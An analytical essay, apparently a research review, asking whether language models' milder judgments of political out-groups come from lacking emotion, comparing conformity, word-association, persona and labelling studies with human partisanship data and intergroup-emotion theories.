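# Does a lack of emotion explain why language models judge out-groups more mildly than people do?

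## What does it mean to say that models are mild partisans because they feel nothing?

People tend to judge members of a rival group (the out-group) more harshly than members of their own (the in-group). Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) that when Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people in 1971 by trivial criteria, such as their taste in abstract painters, the participants still favored their own group. A group with an arbitrary label and no history or shared interest is called a minimal group.

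Partisans in many democracies report warmth toward their own party and coldness toward the other, and political scientists call the distance between the two affective polarization. They often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey item that asks how warmly one feels toward a group from 0 to 100. Surveys have shown the distance growing, according to Cardiff University's *The “affective” in affective polarization* (2024). The term suggests that affect causes this distance. Affect is the broad class of states that are good or bad and more or less aroused, including emotions and moods. If partisan hostility is largely affect, a judge without affect should show less of it.

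Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like candidates for that judge. In some experiments they mark down the out-group less than people do, and a tempting explanation is that they feel nothing. Set out as an argument, this missing-emotion explanation has three premises:

1. Emotion drives much of the penalty that people impose on out-groups.
2. Language models lack emotion.
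3. Language models penalize out-groups less than people do.

The conclusion is that models penalize out-groups less *because* they lack emotion.

### Who has argued this?

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, so this version is a reconstruction from shorter remarks.

The remark closest to this claim comes from Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. They built networks from the words that people and three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) gave in response to about 12,000 cue words, then traced how activation spreads from one word to another. From the gender results, they concluded that human biases often have "evaluative and affective components", whereas model biases are "largely structural and probabilistic in nature". They support this contrast by saying that the human route from "feminine"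 to "forceful" has an excess of negative words and Haiku's does not. This is hard to reconcile with their own results section, which describes a similar excess on Haiku's route.

They also compared political parties. In the human network, words linked to anger, disgust, fear and sadness leaned toward "republican", and words linked to joy and trust leaned toward "democrat". The models separated the parties less. This is the result that bears on partisanship. Abramski and colleagues suggested differences in the training text, limits in how models express emotional content, and political leanings in the models themselves as explanations, and did not appeal to an absence of feeling.

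In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied nearly seven million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, the comments grew more ideologically extreme but less toxic. They write that models have no stable political identities or "intrinsic ingroup and out-group loyalties". But loyalty is different from emotion, since a person can side with a party out of habit, without strong feeling, or be furious at both parties. Wang and colleagues attribute the civility of text written with a model's help to the way developers train models to be polite, which is a rival explanation to a lack of emotion.

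In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments in which party cues, or in one case politicized claims about science, had shifted people's opinions. No model's responses closely matched the human ones. The paper mentions possible causes, such as a tendency to flatter the user or hidden instructions from the developer, but doesn't choose among them.

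### What "feeling nothing" could mean

"Emotion" can mean two things here. A felt emotion is consciously experienced, as when a person feels angry or afraid. A functional emotion is an internal state that plays some of the causal role of an emotion, whether or not it is felt. For example, a state that is triggered by an insult, lowers one's opinion of the insulter and makes punishment more likely would count as functional anger, even in a machine that experiences nothing. Theories of emotion disagree about the extent to which either kind can exist without the other.

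The argument that models are mild partisans because they feel nothing works only if "emotion" means the same thing throughout, and it most easily goes wrong when that meaning shifts. The sentences "Of course a program feels nothing" and "Anger makes people punish their rivals" seem to support the conclusion together, but the first is about felt emotion and the second is mostly about what anger does.

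If the argument is about felt emotion throughout, its defender has to show that the feeling itself makes people harsh, apart from the bodily and mental processes that accompany it. That is hard to show because the two normally occur together in people. If the argument is instead about functional emotion, the claim about people is much easier to test, since an experimenter can provoke anger and measure how ratings change. But the claim about models becomes harder to defend, because showing that they lack consciousness would no longer be enough. Researchers would have to look for internal states that function as emotions do and fail to find them.

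### Whose judgment is it?

"The model" is ambiguous too. Developers first train a network on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and the result is a base model. It has no settled character and will continue a rant as readily as a recipe. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into a helpful assistant with a set manner. The two can behave quite differently toward groups. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favored the in-group and ran down the out-group, but only some of the post-trained ones did. (Pate and colleagues use "base LLM" for something else: a model that has received no character to play.)

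That character is a persona, an identity that a prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a Republican voter. A model with a persona is doing something like acting, and its ratings partly reflect what it has learned about how such voters talk. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with full partisan personas gave wider thermometer gaps than real American survey respondents. They credited their own party with every positive trait listed and the opposing party with every negative one. Deleting only the part of the persona that described its feelings about the parties brought the gap down to the survey value. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) found that simulated jurors were harsher toward defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient toward those who shared it. The amount of detail in the persona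 also matters. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) matched human identity-based behavior more closely when they gave base models rich life stories.

This shows that a model can give harsh partisan ratings on request, so if models lack emotion, that doesn't make such ratings impossible. The missing-emotion explanation could still be right, because it is most naturally a claim about a model answering as itself, and a model might play an angry partisan without feeling anger, as a calm actor can.

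When a model answers as itself, it is unclear what its in-group could be, since it belongs to no party. Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a minimal group ("Group Blue") and also used memberships that models really have, as AI systems or as members of a particular model family. Pate and colleagues compared their models with Democratic respondents because most models lean left. But leaning left is a weaker tie than belonging to a party, and a model's small penalty against the out-group may reflect only that weaker tie.

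### Gap, bonus and penalty

Take three actors who do exactly the same thing. One belongs to the judge's in-group, one to the out-group, and one carries no group label. Write *R*(in), *R*(out) and *R*(none) for their average ratings. Then:

- gap = *R*(in) − *R*(out)
- in-group bonus = *R*(in) − *R*(none)
- out-group penalty = *R*(none) − *R*(out)

The bonus and the penalty always add up to the gap. Here is an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100:

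| Judge | In-group | No label | Out-group | Gap | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 55 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Model | 60 | 55 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The unlabelled actor lets us separate hostility to the out-group from generosity to one's own side. People's gap is 30 points wider than the model's, and 10 of those points come from people's greater generosity to their own side. Without the unlabelled actor, one might attribute all 30 to hostility. A model could match people's penalty and still show a smaller gap because it gave no bonus, even though it would be no milder toward the out-group.

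Many published studies don't include an actor with no group label. In the same sentence-completion study, Hu and colleagues found that the odds of being positive were 93% higher for in-group sentences than for out-group ones, and the odds of being negative were 115% higher for out-group sentences. Both figures compare "we" directly with "they", without a neutral baseline, so they don't show how much of the gap is a bonus for the in-group and how much is a penalty for the out-group.

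Soffer and colleagues included a neutral condition, in which the peers had no group label. They showed a model a question with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers, and counted how often the model gave up its own answer for theirs. It did so in 13.3% of trials with unlabelled peers, 16.7% with in-group peers and 7.6% with out-group peers. Relative to the neutral condition, the in-group bonus was about 3.5 points and the out-group penalty about 5.6. For people, they cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, where the rates were 32% in the neutral condition, 58% with the in-group and 8% with the out-group, a bonus of 26 points and a penalty of 24.

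The models are far milder by that count, but their rate started at 13.3%, so it couldn't have fallen by 24 points. As a share of the starting rate, the out-group label cut conformity by three quarters in people and by roughly two fifths in the models. When the labels were only Blue and Green, the models' rate fell to 4.2%, a drop of about two thirds, which is not far from the human figure. These figures also measure whose word a judge trusts, and a judge can distrust a group without condemning it.

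Whether the model comes out milder than people can also depend on the units. Researchers often divide a gap by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their average. In the invented example, the gap is 40 points for people and 10 for the model. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the model's have a standard deviation of 4, the standardized gap is 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 for people and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 for the model, which makes the model the harsher of the two.

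Both numbers are correct. The gap in points measures how much better the in-group actor fares, while the standardized gap measures how cleanly the group label separates the ratings. The model docks the out-group actor only a little but almost every time, whereas people disagree so much that many of them rate the out-group actor quite well. A small spread is plausible for models, since Pate and colleagues note that simulated survey answers are less diverse than human ones. The raw penalty is the natural measure for the missing-emotion explanation, which is about how severely the out-group is judged. A paper that reports only standardized effects may not reveal the raw penalty.

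### Where the argument can break

Each premise can be false while the other two are true.

There is some reason to believe that emotion drives people's harsher judgments of out-groups. In *How people talk about each other* (2022), a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, anger and disgust appeared disproportionately in tweets about the out-group. But an angry tweet may be a performance, or the anger may follow from a low opinion already formed. Thermometer scores are also ambiguous evidence of emotion. The Cardiff University essay points out that people who report "cold feelings" toward a party may be evaluating it negatively, as they might a film, without reporting any emotion. Its author suspects that the surveys mostly measure such evaluations, along with the values and identities behind them. If so, a judge with the same values but no emotions might be just as harsh.

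The claim that models lack emotion could be false on the functional reading even if no model feels anything. In *Outraged AI* (2025), three of the four models tested showed a stronger link than people did between the emotion they reported after an unfair offer and their decision to punish. A reported emotion doesn't prove that an inner state causes the punishment, but the result makes it risky to assume that models lack emotion in this sense.

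Whether models are milder than people at all depends on the model and the task. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) assigned models to minimal groups and had them divide ten points between an in-group peer and an out-group peer. When the model could not keep any points for itself, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its own group by 9.6 points out of 10 on the basis of the label alone, so a person could hardly show more bias on this task. When the model could keep points, the figure dropped to about 2. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in both versions.

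Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Drink causes many car crashes, tram drivers are sober, and trams crash less than cars. These facts don't show that sobriety explains the trams' record, because trams run on rails and might keep much of that record even with drunk drivers. Post-training could play the same role for a model as rails do for a tram. If developers have trained a model to treat named groups evenly, its penalty might stay small even if it had emotions.

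The word "much" in the first premise also matters. In the invented figures, people's penalty is 25 points and the model's is 5. If emotion accounts for 10 of the people's 25 points, then people without emotion would still dock the out-group actor 15 points, three times what the model does. Missing emotion could then explain at most half of the 20-point difference, and the other half would need another cause.

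## Do language models penalize out-groups less than people do?

A clean test of whether language models penalize out-groups less than people do would ask both to judge the same actors on the same scale, include an actor with no group label, and give the models no persona. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and whether the models appear milder than people depends a good deal on which condition is missing.

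### Following a rival group's wrong answer

The conformity experiment by Soffer and colleagues, which uses human figures from 1990, comes closest to answering this question. It tested twelve post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The questions covered science, logic puzzles and a text version of Solomon Asch's task, in which a participant says which of three lines is as long as a fourth. A question counted only if the model had first answered it correctly alone, so conforming always meant switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

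The average over all group labels hides large differences. Besides the arbitrary Blue and Green groups, the experimenters labelled peers as AI systems or humans, and as members of the model's own family or of OpenAI's GPT family. They also ran everything a second time with an instruction to reason before answering. These are the rates at which people and models adopted the wrong answer, along with the share of the starting rate that disappears when the peers belong to the out-group:

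| Judges and labels | No label | In-group | Out-group | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1990 | 32% | 58% | 8% | 75% |
| Models, all labels | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 42% |
| Models, Blue or Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 68% |
| Models, own family or GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 48% |
| Models, AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 11% |
| Models reasoning first, all labels | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 17% |
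| Models reasoning first, Blue or Green | 6.7% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 29% |

The models penalize out-groups less than people do in every row when the penalty is measured in percentage points, but when it is measured as a share, their penalty is close to people's with the Blue and Green labels.

It isn't clear which measure is better. The change in percentage points shows how many judgments the label changed, which is what matters to the people being judged. The proportional change corrects for the models' low starting rate, but it makes a fall from 4% to 1% equal to a fall from 32% to 8%.

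The models' average starting rate is somewhat unreliable because one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raises it. That model conformed to unlabelled peers 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without it, the average starting rate would be roughly 11%. It also conformed less under every label, including its own group's, so part of the apparent out-group penalty in the averages comes from this one model's reaction to any label. People may also start higher for reasons unrelated to groups. They answered in public, where standing alone can be embarrassing, whereas the models read seven letters in a prompt.

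The models hardly discounted humans, even though "human" is the only label in the experiment that marks a real and obvious difference from the model. The fall from 13.3% to 11.8% is small enough to be chance. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-training rewards deference to people, which may cancel the penalty. Alternatively, the models may already have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the "no label" condition was not neutral and the human label added nothing.

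Reasoning first makes the models milder by both measures. It halves the starting rate and shrinks the out-group effect until only the Blue and Green labels still have a detectable one. The paper's appendix suggests an explanation related to the missing-emotion one. Human group bias grew out of an evolutionary past in which survival depended on small groups, whereas a model has no group to belong to and no reputation to protect. On this account, the model picked up the bias from human text without the motive behind it, so the bias is easier to override than it is in people.

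That suggestion is about motives rather than feelings, and the experiment doesn't test it. A more mundane possibility is that a model that works through a question is surer of the right answer, so peers sway it less, whatever their group. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how people's bias changes when they also have to explain their reasoning first, and the paper has no human data on that.

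The drop in conformity is harder to read as hostility given what happened when the peers carried no group label but lacked a "safety-aligned" credential. Conformity then fell to 6.2%, lower than the 7.6% for out-group peers, so a model can discount a source this much without any rivalry. Another result points toward hostility. When six in-group peers gave the wrong answer and one out-group peer gave the right one, the models followed the wrong majority 21.4% of the time, more than when all seven peers were wrong. In Asch's experiment, a single correct ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but that ally had no group label, so it remains open whether people would react to a correct outsider as the models did.

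### Emotion words and polite comments

The word-association study by Abramski and colleagues is the only one here that uses the same method to measure something like partisan emotion in people and in models. It covered eight emotions, with nearly a thousand words for each. People separated the parties most. Haiku was close to neutral, and fear was the only negative emotion it reliably associated more with one party.

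However, all three models linked some emotions to the opposite party from the one people did. Llama 3 leaned the opposite way from people on all eight emotions, tying anger and disgust to Democrats. Mistral tied every emotion, including joy, more closely to Republicans. All three models linked trust more to Republicans, while people linked it more to Democrats. A lack of feeling might reduce an emotional difference between the parties, but it doesn't explain why the difference would reverse.

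The result also depends on how the researchers rescaled the activation scores, which they had to do because central words in a network collect activation from everywhere. There are two common methods. One produced the pattern above. With the other, people associated all eight emotions more strongly with Republicans, including both joy and sadness. Abramski and colleagues chose the first because it fitted a theory that opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. They are open about this, but it means that the sharply polarized human pattern is partly a product of the theory used to select it.

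Nobody recorded which party the human respondents supported. The human network pools everyone's associations, so it shows how English speakers as a whole connect the parties with emotion words, but it can't show how Democrats judge Republicans. The models were not milder than people on other groups. People showed less bias than the models between religions, and almost none between sexual orientations, where all three models showed some.

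The other evidence people cite that language models are mild is Wang and colleagues' finding that hostility on Reddit fell after ChatGPT came out. They compared the months around its release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. The drop is real but small. Their toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or roughly 1%. Their hostility score, which rises as a comment's wording gets closer in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504.

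Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. Because the drop was no larger toward opponents, the out-group penalty, which is the extra hostility shown to opponents, barely changed.

It is also unclear how much of the new politeness came from models. Wang and colleagues had no record of who used ChatGPT and had to guess from the wording of comments. Hostility also fell in the comments they classed as human-written, and the drop was clearest among the most active users, whose writing showed the fewest signs of machine help. Wang and colleagues think polite machine-written comments may have changed the forum's tone and that people then followed it. They found no notable change in how much anger, fear, sadness or surprise the comments expressed. Text can evidently become less hostile without becoming less emotional, which counts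 against explaining lower hostility by lower emotion.

### When the model plays a partisan

Studies that assign the model a party in the prompt do not usually find it milder than people. In 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5 impersonate 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Study and fill in feeling thermometers for them. The average gap between ratings of the two parties was about 60 degrees among the impersonated partisans, compared with about 55 among the real ones.

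The model exaggerates the gap only modestly, by five degrees, but its answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 16 degrees against 31 for people. Divided by the standard deviation, the gap is about 1.8 for people and 3.7 for the model. The comparison again depends on the units, since the model is slightly colder than people in degrees but about twice as cold in standard deviations. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its answers to an identical prompt changed between April and July of that year.

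In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) studied how hostility changes. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings on five policy areas and discussed them. The voters took the same survey before and after the event. Five of its questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, were about people on the other side, such as whether "those people" don't know enough. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each voter from 13 characteristics, including party, age and income, and asked five models the questions with and without the briefing.

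| Judges | Change in hostility after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 looked harsher than people on this test because its personas became more hostile where people became less hostile. This held for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Three other models looked far more forgiving because their personas' hostility fell five to seven times as much as people's did.

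Personas can also become more hostile and still be less hostile than people. Wali and Tayyab give the starting levels for two of the questions, and on both, GPT-5.1's personas began well below people, at 4.75 against 5.97 and 4.47 against 7.67. If the average rise of half a point applied to these two questions, the personas would still finish milder than the voters. Wali and Tayyab set the starting levels aside because they were interested in the change, but the level matters at least as much for the out-group penalty.

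The treatments also differed. The voters spent time in moderated small groups and heard competing experts, so meeting opponents may have softened them more than the reading did. When the researchers added a simulated discussion with peers, GPT-5.1's rise in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17. When they replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Because the models' answers shift this much after reading unrelated to politics, they are a poor measure of hostility, real or simulated.

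Wali and Tayyab's explanation is that each model conforms to its stereotype of the persona instead of weighing the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy. In a version of the test that explicitly named the parties, GPT-5.1's personas grew harsher about the opposing party (+0.24) and kinder about their own (−1.09), while Gemini's did the reverse. The researchers concede that they can't distinguish a stereotype that overrides reasoning from ordinary associations learned in training, but in both cases the hostility belongs to the character that the model is playing.

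### The Spanish party leaders

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run ahead of Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. Unlike most other experiments, it included an unlabelled condition. The researchers collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. After removing names and party labels, they showed each post to 300 personas four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. One model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, played all the personas and answered whether each one supported the post (+1), was neutral (0) or rejected it (−1). The text was the same each time, so any difference had to come from the name.

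The persona descriptions covered biography and moral or cultural values and never mentioned party or ideology. In a separate conversation each persona placed itself on a left–right scale, and the researchers used the answer only to sort the results. These are the average changes in support when a name appeared:

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
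| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Almost all the effects of adding a leader's name to a post were penalties. Abascal's name lowered left personas' support six times as much as Sánchez's did, but even Sánchez's name lowered it on average. The closest thing to an in-group bonus was on the economy, where Sánchez's name raised left personas' support by 0.04. On corruption, every group penalized every leader, including its own. On other topics, the name of the politically nearest leader generally lowered support little or not at all. Yeste and colleagues point to research in which people also react more to cues from the opposing party than to cues from their own.

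This doesn't show whether the penalty is larger or smaller than people's. The human data come from 48 monthly surveys by Spain's public polling institute, the CIS, in which respondents rated the leaders from 1 to 10. The researchers compared only the order of the leaders and the direction of each difference. Both matched in all three groups over the whole period, but the researchers state that the sizes of the differences can't be compared.

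The respondents' and personas' ratings can't be compared directly, because the respondents rated Sánchez and Abascal themselves, while the personas rated posts attributed to them. A voter who detests Abascal may still agree with a post about rent that bears his name. Left-wing respondents gave Sánchez 6.23 and Abascal 1.40, a difference of 4.83 on a scale with a range of 9, or 54% of the range. The left personas' ratings differed by 0.24 between the two names on a scale with a range of 2, or 12%. These figures don't show that the model is a quarter as partisan as people. A fair comparison would need Spaniards to judge the same posts under the same four conditions, or the personas to rate the leaders, which Yeste and colleagues list as a next step.

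The paper finds no difference in the size of the penalty, and it doesn't use emotion to explain its results. It attributes them to what the model learned about Spanish politics from its training text. The dates support this explanation. Right-wing respondents had the same order of preference as the model's right-wing personas in every survey up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as right-wing voters came to like Abascal more. The model's training data end in June 2024, and its right-wing personas seem to have kept the opinions of that time.

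Some of the penalty may not be partisan. A post that speaks for the government makes little sense under an opposition leader's name, and readers might mark it down because it is confusing, whatever they think of that leader. Penalties were largest for such mismatches. The average was 0.15 to 0.23 with an implausible name, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 with the true author's name, depending on how the researchers had described the personas. The groups of posts differ, however, so the names may not explain the whole gap.

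### Party labels without a persona

The two remaining studies gave models party labels and had them answer as themselves. Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants to reach. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law and which party's leaders backed it. Telling some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved their opinions toward their party's position. Together, the four original experiments had 8,558 participants and dozens of conditions.

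The researchers ranked the conditions by how much support each produced, once for people and once for models, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Most were far lower and a few were negative. In the experiment on party polarization, the models matched the direction of people's opinion changes in 17% to 54% of conditions.

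The low scores are good evidence that models respond to party cues differently than people do, but no evidence that they respond more mildly, because the scores compare the ranking of the shifts and ignore their size. A model that shifted a tenth as far as people in every condition would score a perfect 1, and so would one that shifted ten times as far. A low score means that the model's shifts rank in a different order across conditions than people's do.

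Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers dropped a model from an experiment if more than a tenth of its answers were missing in any condition, and only three of the ten models answered enough questions to stay in all four experiments. They excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from every one. The models most cautious about politics may well be the mildest, and the study has the least data on them. A model that declines to rate a party's policy doesn't penalize it, but the refusal seems more likely to reflect caution instilled in training than a lack of anger.

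The clearest case of models reacting *more* strongly than people comes from a text-labelling task. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated a 2018 experiment in which ten people had labelled 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration. Some statements carried the name of a randomly chosen party, and the others had none. The researchers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models, with no persona in the main test.

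People read statements more positively when they were labeled with the far-left Greens and more negatively when they were labeled with the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the two centrist parties didn't affect people's judgments, but all four labels affected the models'. The Freedom Party's name made the models 17 percentage points more likely to call a statement negative, and the Greens' name made them 14 points more likely to call it positive. The labels still affected the models' judgments when the models were told to ignore the party.

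The label affects the language models more than people, but how much more depends on the units. In the statistical model that adjusts for each statement's content, the coefficient for the Freedom Party label is −0.75 for people and −2.93 for the language models, nearly four times as large. Coefficients of this kind, like standardized gaps, grow when a judge is consistent, and the language models were very consistent. In percentages, the difference is real but far smaller than fourfold. When a statement already read as negative without a label, adding the Freedom Party's name led the language models to call it negative almost every time, compared with 80% of the time for people.

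Labeling a statement negative toward immigration is an interpretation, and a Freedom Party supporter could agree with it. Someone who knows Austrian politics has good reason to read a vague sentence about "managing" immigration differently when it comes from the Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested this idea on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, where the parties' positions are harder to guess, and found no systematic differences between the parties. If the models had simply disliked the Freedom Party, they should have rated those statements more negatively too when its name was attached. The models therefore appear to rely on party names as clues more heavily than people do. This is a kind of bias, but not an out-group penalty in the sense that the missing-emotion explanation requires.

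### Milder, similar or harsher

Sorted by direction, and by whether the model was playing someone, the results look like this:

| Result | Task | Persona? | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | Following out-group peers' wrong answers (Soffer and colleagues) | No | Percentage points, and as a share for most labels |
| Milder | Linking emotion words to parties (Abramski and colleagues) | No | Older models; depends on the rescaling, and respondents' parties are unknown |
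| Milder | Views of the other side before a briefing, GPT-5.1 (Wali and Tayyab) | Yes | Two questions only |
| Milder | Change in those views after a briefing, Claude, Gemini and Llama (Wali and Tayyab) | Yes | Hostility fell five to seven times as much as in people |
| Similar | Following wrong answers from Blue or Green peers (Soffer and colleagues) | No | Share of the starting rate, without reasoning first |
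| Similar | Ranking Spanish party leaders (Yeste and colleagues) | Yes | Order and direction only |
| Harsher | Party thermometers, GPT-3.5 | Yes | Slightly in degrees, twofold in standard deviations |
| Harsher | Change in views of the other side after a briefing, GPT-5.1 (Wali and Tayyab) | Yes | Hostility rose where people's fell |
| Harsher | Labelling statements on immigration (Vallejo Vera and Driggers) | No | Stronger use of party names as clues |
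| Unclear | Party cues and opinions on policy (Pate and colleagues) | Mostly no | Pattern compared, size ignored |
| Unclear | Political comments on Reddit (Wang and colleagues) | No | Equal drop toward allies and opponents |

The missing-emotion explanation mostly concerns the rows without a persona. Among those, only the conformity experiment has both a real in-group and a human figure for the same kind of judgment. It supports a narrow version of the premise, that an out-group label changes fewer of these models' judgments than of people's. This may not hold for newer models, since the 2026 models in Chen's experiment with arbitrary groups ranged from perfect fairness to giving their own side nearly everything. Those models presumably all have, or lack, emotion to about the same degree, so something else must explain the differences among them.

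## What do emotion-based theories of partisanship predict for a judge without emotion?

Theories of partisanship differ on where emotion enters a judgment. In some, emotion produces the hostility toward the out-group. In others, it influences an opinion before any thinking starts, or determines whether a person questions an old loyalty. A lack of emotion can explain language models' milder judgments only if emotion produces the hostility, so that removing it makes the out-group penalty much smaller.

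We can see which theories qualify by imagining a judge who resembles an ordinary partisan, with the same party, beliefs and memories, but lacks the emotional step. This judge lacks functional emotion, because these theories describe emotions largely by their causes and effects. If the judge lost only the feeling and kept a state with the same causes and effects, the theories would predict the same judgments as they do for people.

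One invented case can illustrate all four theories. A Democrat reads in a newspaper that a Republican senator charged family holidays to his office budget. In other versions of the story, the senator is a Democrat or the newspaper doesn't mention his party. Any reader might condemn a senator for misusing public money, so the out-group penalty is only the extra condemnation that the Republican receives compared with the senator of unknown party.

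### Anger on behalf of the group

*Intergroup Emotions Theory* (Mackie and Smith, 2018) describes emotions that people feel as members of a group, even when nothing has happened to them personally. The process starts when someone reading the news thinks of herself as a Democrat and cares about the party. She then judges the news by what it means for Democrats, which psychologists call an appraisal. The appraisal produces an emotion, which prepares her to act in a particular way. If she thinks Republicans are cheating people like her and Democrats are strong enough to stop them, she gets angry and wants to confront them. If she thinks Democrats are too weak, she is more likely to feel fear and keep her distance.

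People's feelings change depending on which of their own groups they have in mind. In a 2008 experiment that Mackie and Smith describe, researchers led some American students to think of themselves as Americans and others to think of themselves as students. Those thinking of themselves as Americans reported more anger at Muslims than those thinking of themselves as students (an average of 1.20 versus 0.84) and less anger at the police (1.81 versus 2.11).

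Without emotion, the reader would still believe that a Republican had cheated people like her, and that belief alone would probably make her rate the senator more harshly. But she would lose the urge to act on it, such as by demanding his resignation or giving money to his opponent. The theory therefore implies that a lack of emotion should reduce punishment more than it reduces harsh ratings.

The theory doesn't specify how much of a rating comes from the appraisal and how much from the anger. In one experiment, an insult from an out-group raised participants' anger by 4.36 points, but by only 2.91 points, a third less, when they had a reason to blame any tension they felt on their physical surroundings. This suggests that part of people's anger at an out-group depends on how they interpret their own bodily tension, and a judge with no such tension would lack that part. But the experiment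 measured anger, so it can't show how much smaller that judge's penalty against the out-group would be.

Threat would matter less to a judge without emotion. Mackie and Smith report studies in which threats from an out-group provoked anger and disgust, which increased the desire to retaliate. *Threats, Emotions, and Affective Polarization* (2023) similarly argues that threat increases partisan hostility through fear, anxiety and anger. It treats emotion as an important pathway, so threat could also increase hostility in other ways. For example, a Democrat who felt nothing could still conclude that a dishonest opponent is more dangerous when the opponent's party is about to take power.

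In a judge without emotion, the in-group bonus might shrink even more than the out-group penalty. Mackie and Smith conclude that warmth toward one's own group drives bias more than hostility toward others does. White Americans, for example, tend to oppose affirmative action but also oppose outright discrimination against minorities, which looks more like protecting their own group than wanting to harm another. In one exception, fans of rival baseball teams cared more about the other team's losses than about their own team's gains.

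People who identify strongly with a group also reinterpret its misdeeds to avoid feeling guilty. A judge who couldn't feel guilt would have less reason to make excuses for a Democratic senator. In the conformity experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the models fell further short of people on the bonus than on the penalty. We would expect this if the bonus depends more on emotion, but the starting rates differed too much for the comparison to be strong evidence.

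Deliberation could still help by changing the appraisal. The reader might come to think of herself as an American instead of a Democrat, or see the affair as one man's dishonesty.

All of this assumes the judge belongs to a party. Mackie and Smith treat membership as a precondition, since a person who doesn't feel like a Democrat can't feel anger as one. Their theory would therefore predict little partisan anger from a language model answering as itself, even if the model could feel anger. So a mild rating is weak evidence that the model can't feel anger.

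### Winning and losing

In *Expressive Partisanship*, Huddy, Mason and Aarøe (2015) argue that people are drawn into political campaigns because party loyalty is an identity, which makes the party's victories and defeats personal. They contrast this expressive view with the instrumental view, on which loyalty is a running tally of how well the party performs and how closely its policies match one's own preferences. In *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity*, Huddy and Bankert (2017) describe a scale that measures the strength of partisan identity. In Britain, 27% of respondents agreed with the item "When people criticize this party, it feels like a personal insult".

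On the expressive view, a threat to a party's chances makes its supporters angry, and reassurance makes them enthusiastic. Both reactions are stronger in people who identify more strongly with the party, and both move people to act. Huddy and colleagues tested this with blog messages that threatened or reassured a party. Messages that threatened the party's position on health care and gay marriage didn't make people angrier, even those who held that position most strongly. Threats to the party's electoral standing produced stronger emotions.

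On this account, a strong Democrat should be pleased by the Republican senator's scandal, because it is good news for her party. Huddy and Bankert cite a study in which strong partisans took pleasure in bad news about the other party's candidate, and even in terrible events such as rising American military deaths in Iraq. A pleased reader may condemn the senator as harshly as an angry one. To make the Democrat angry, the story would have to include a threat to her party, for instance that the senator is likely to win anyway and give Republicans control of the Senate.

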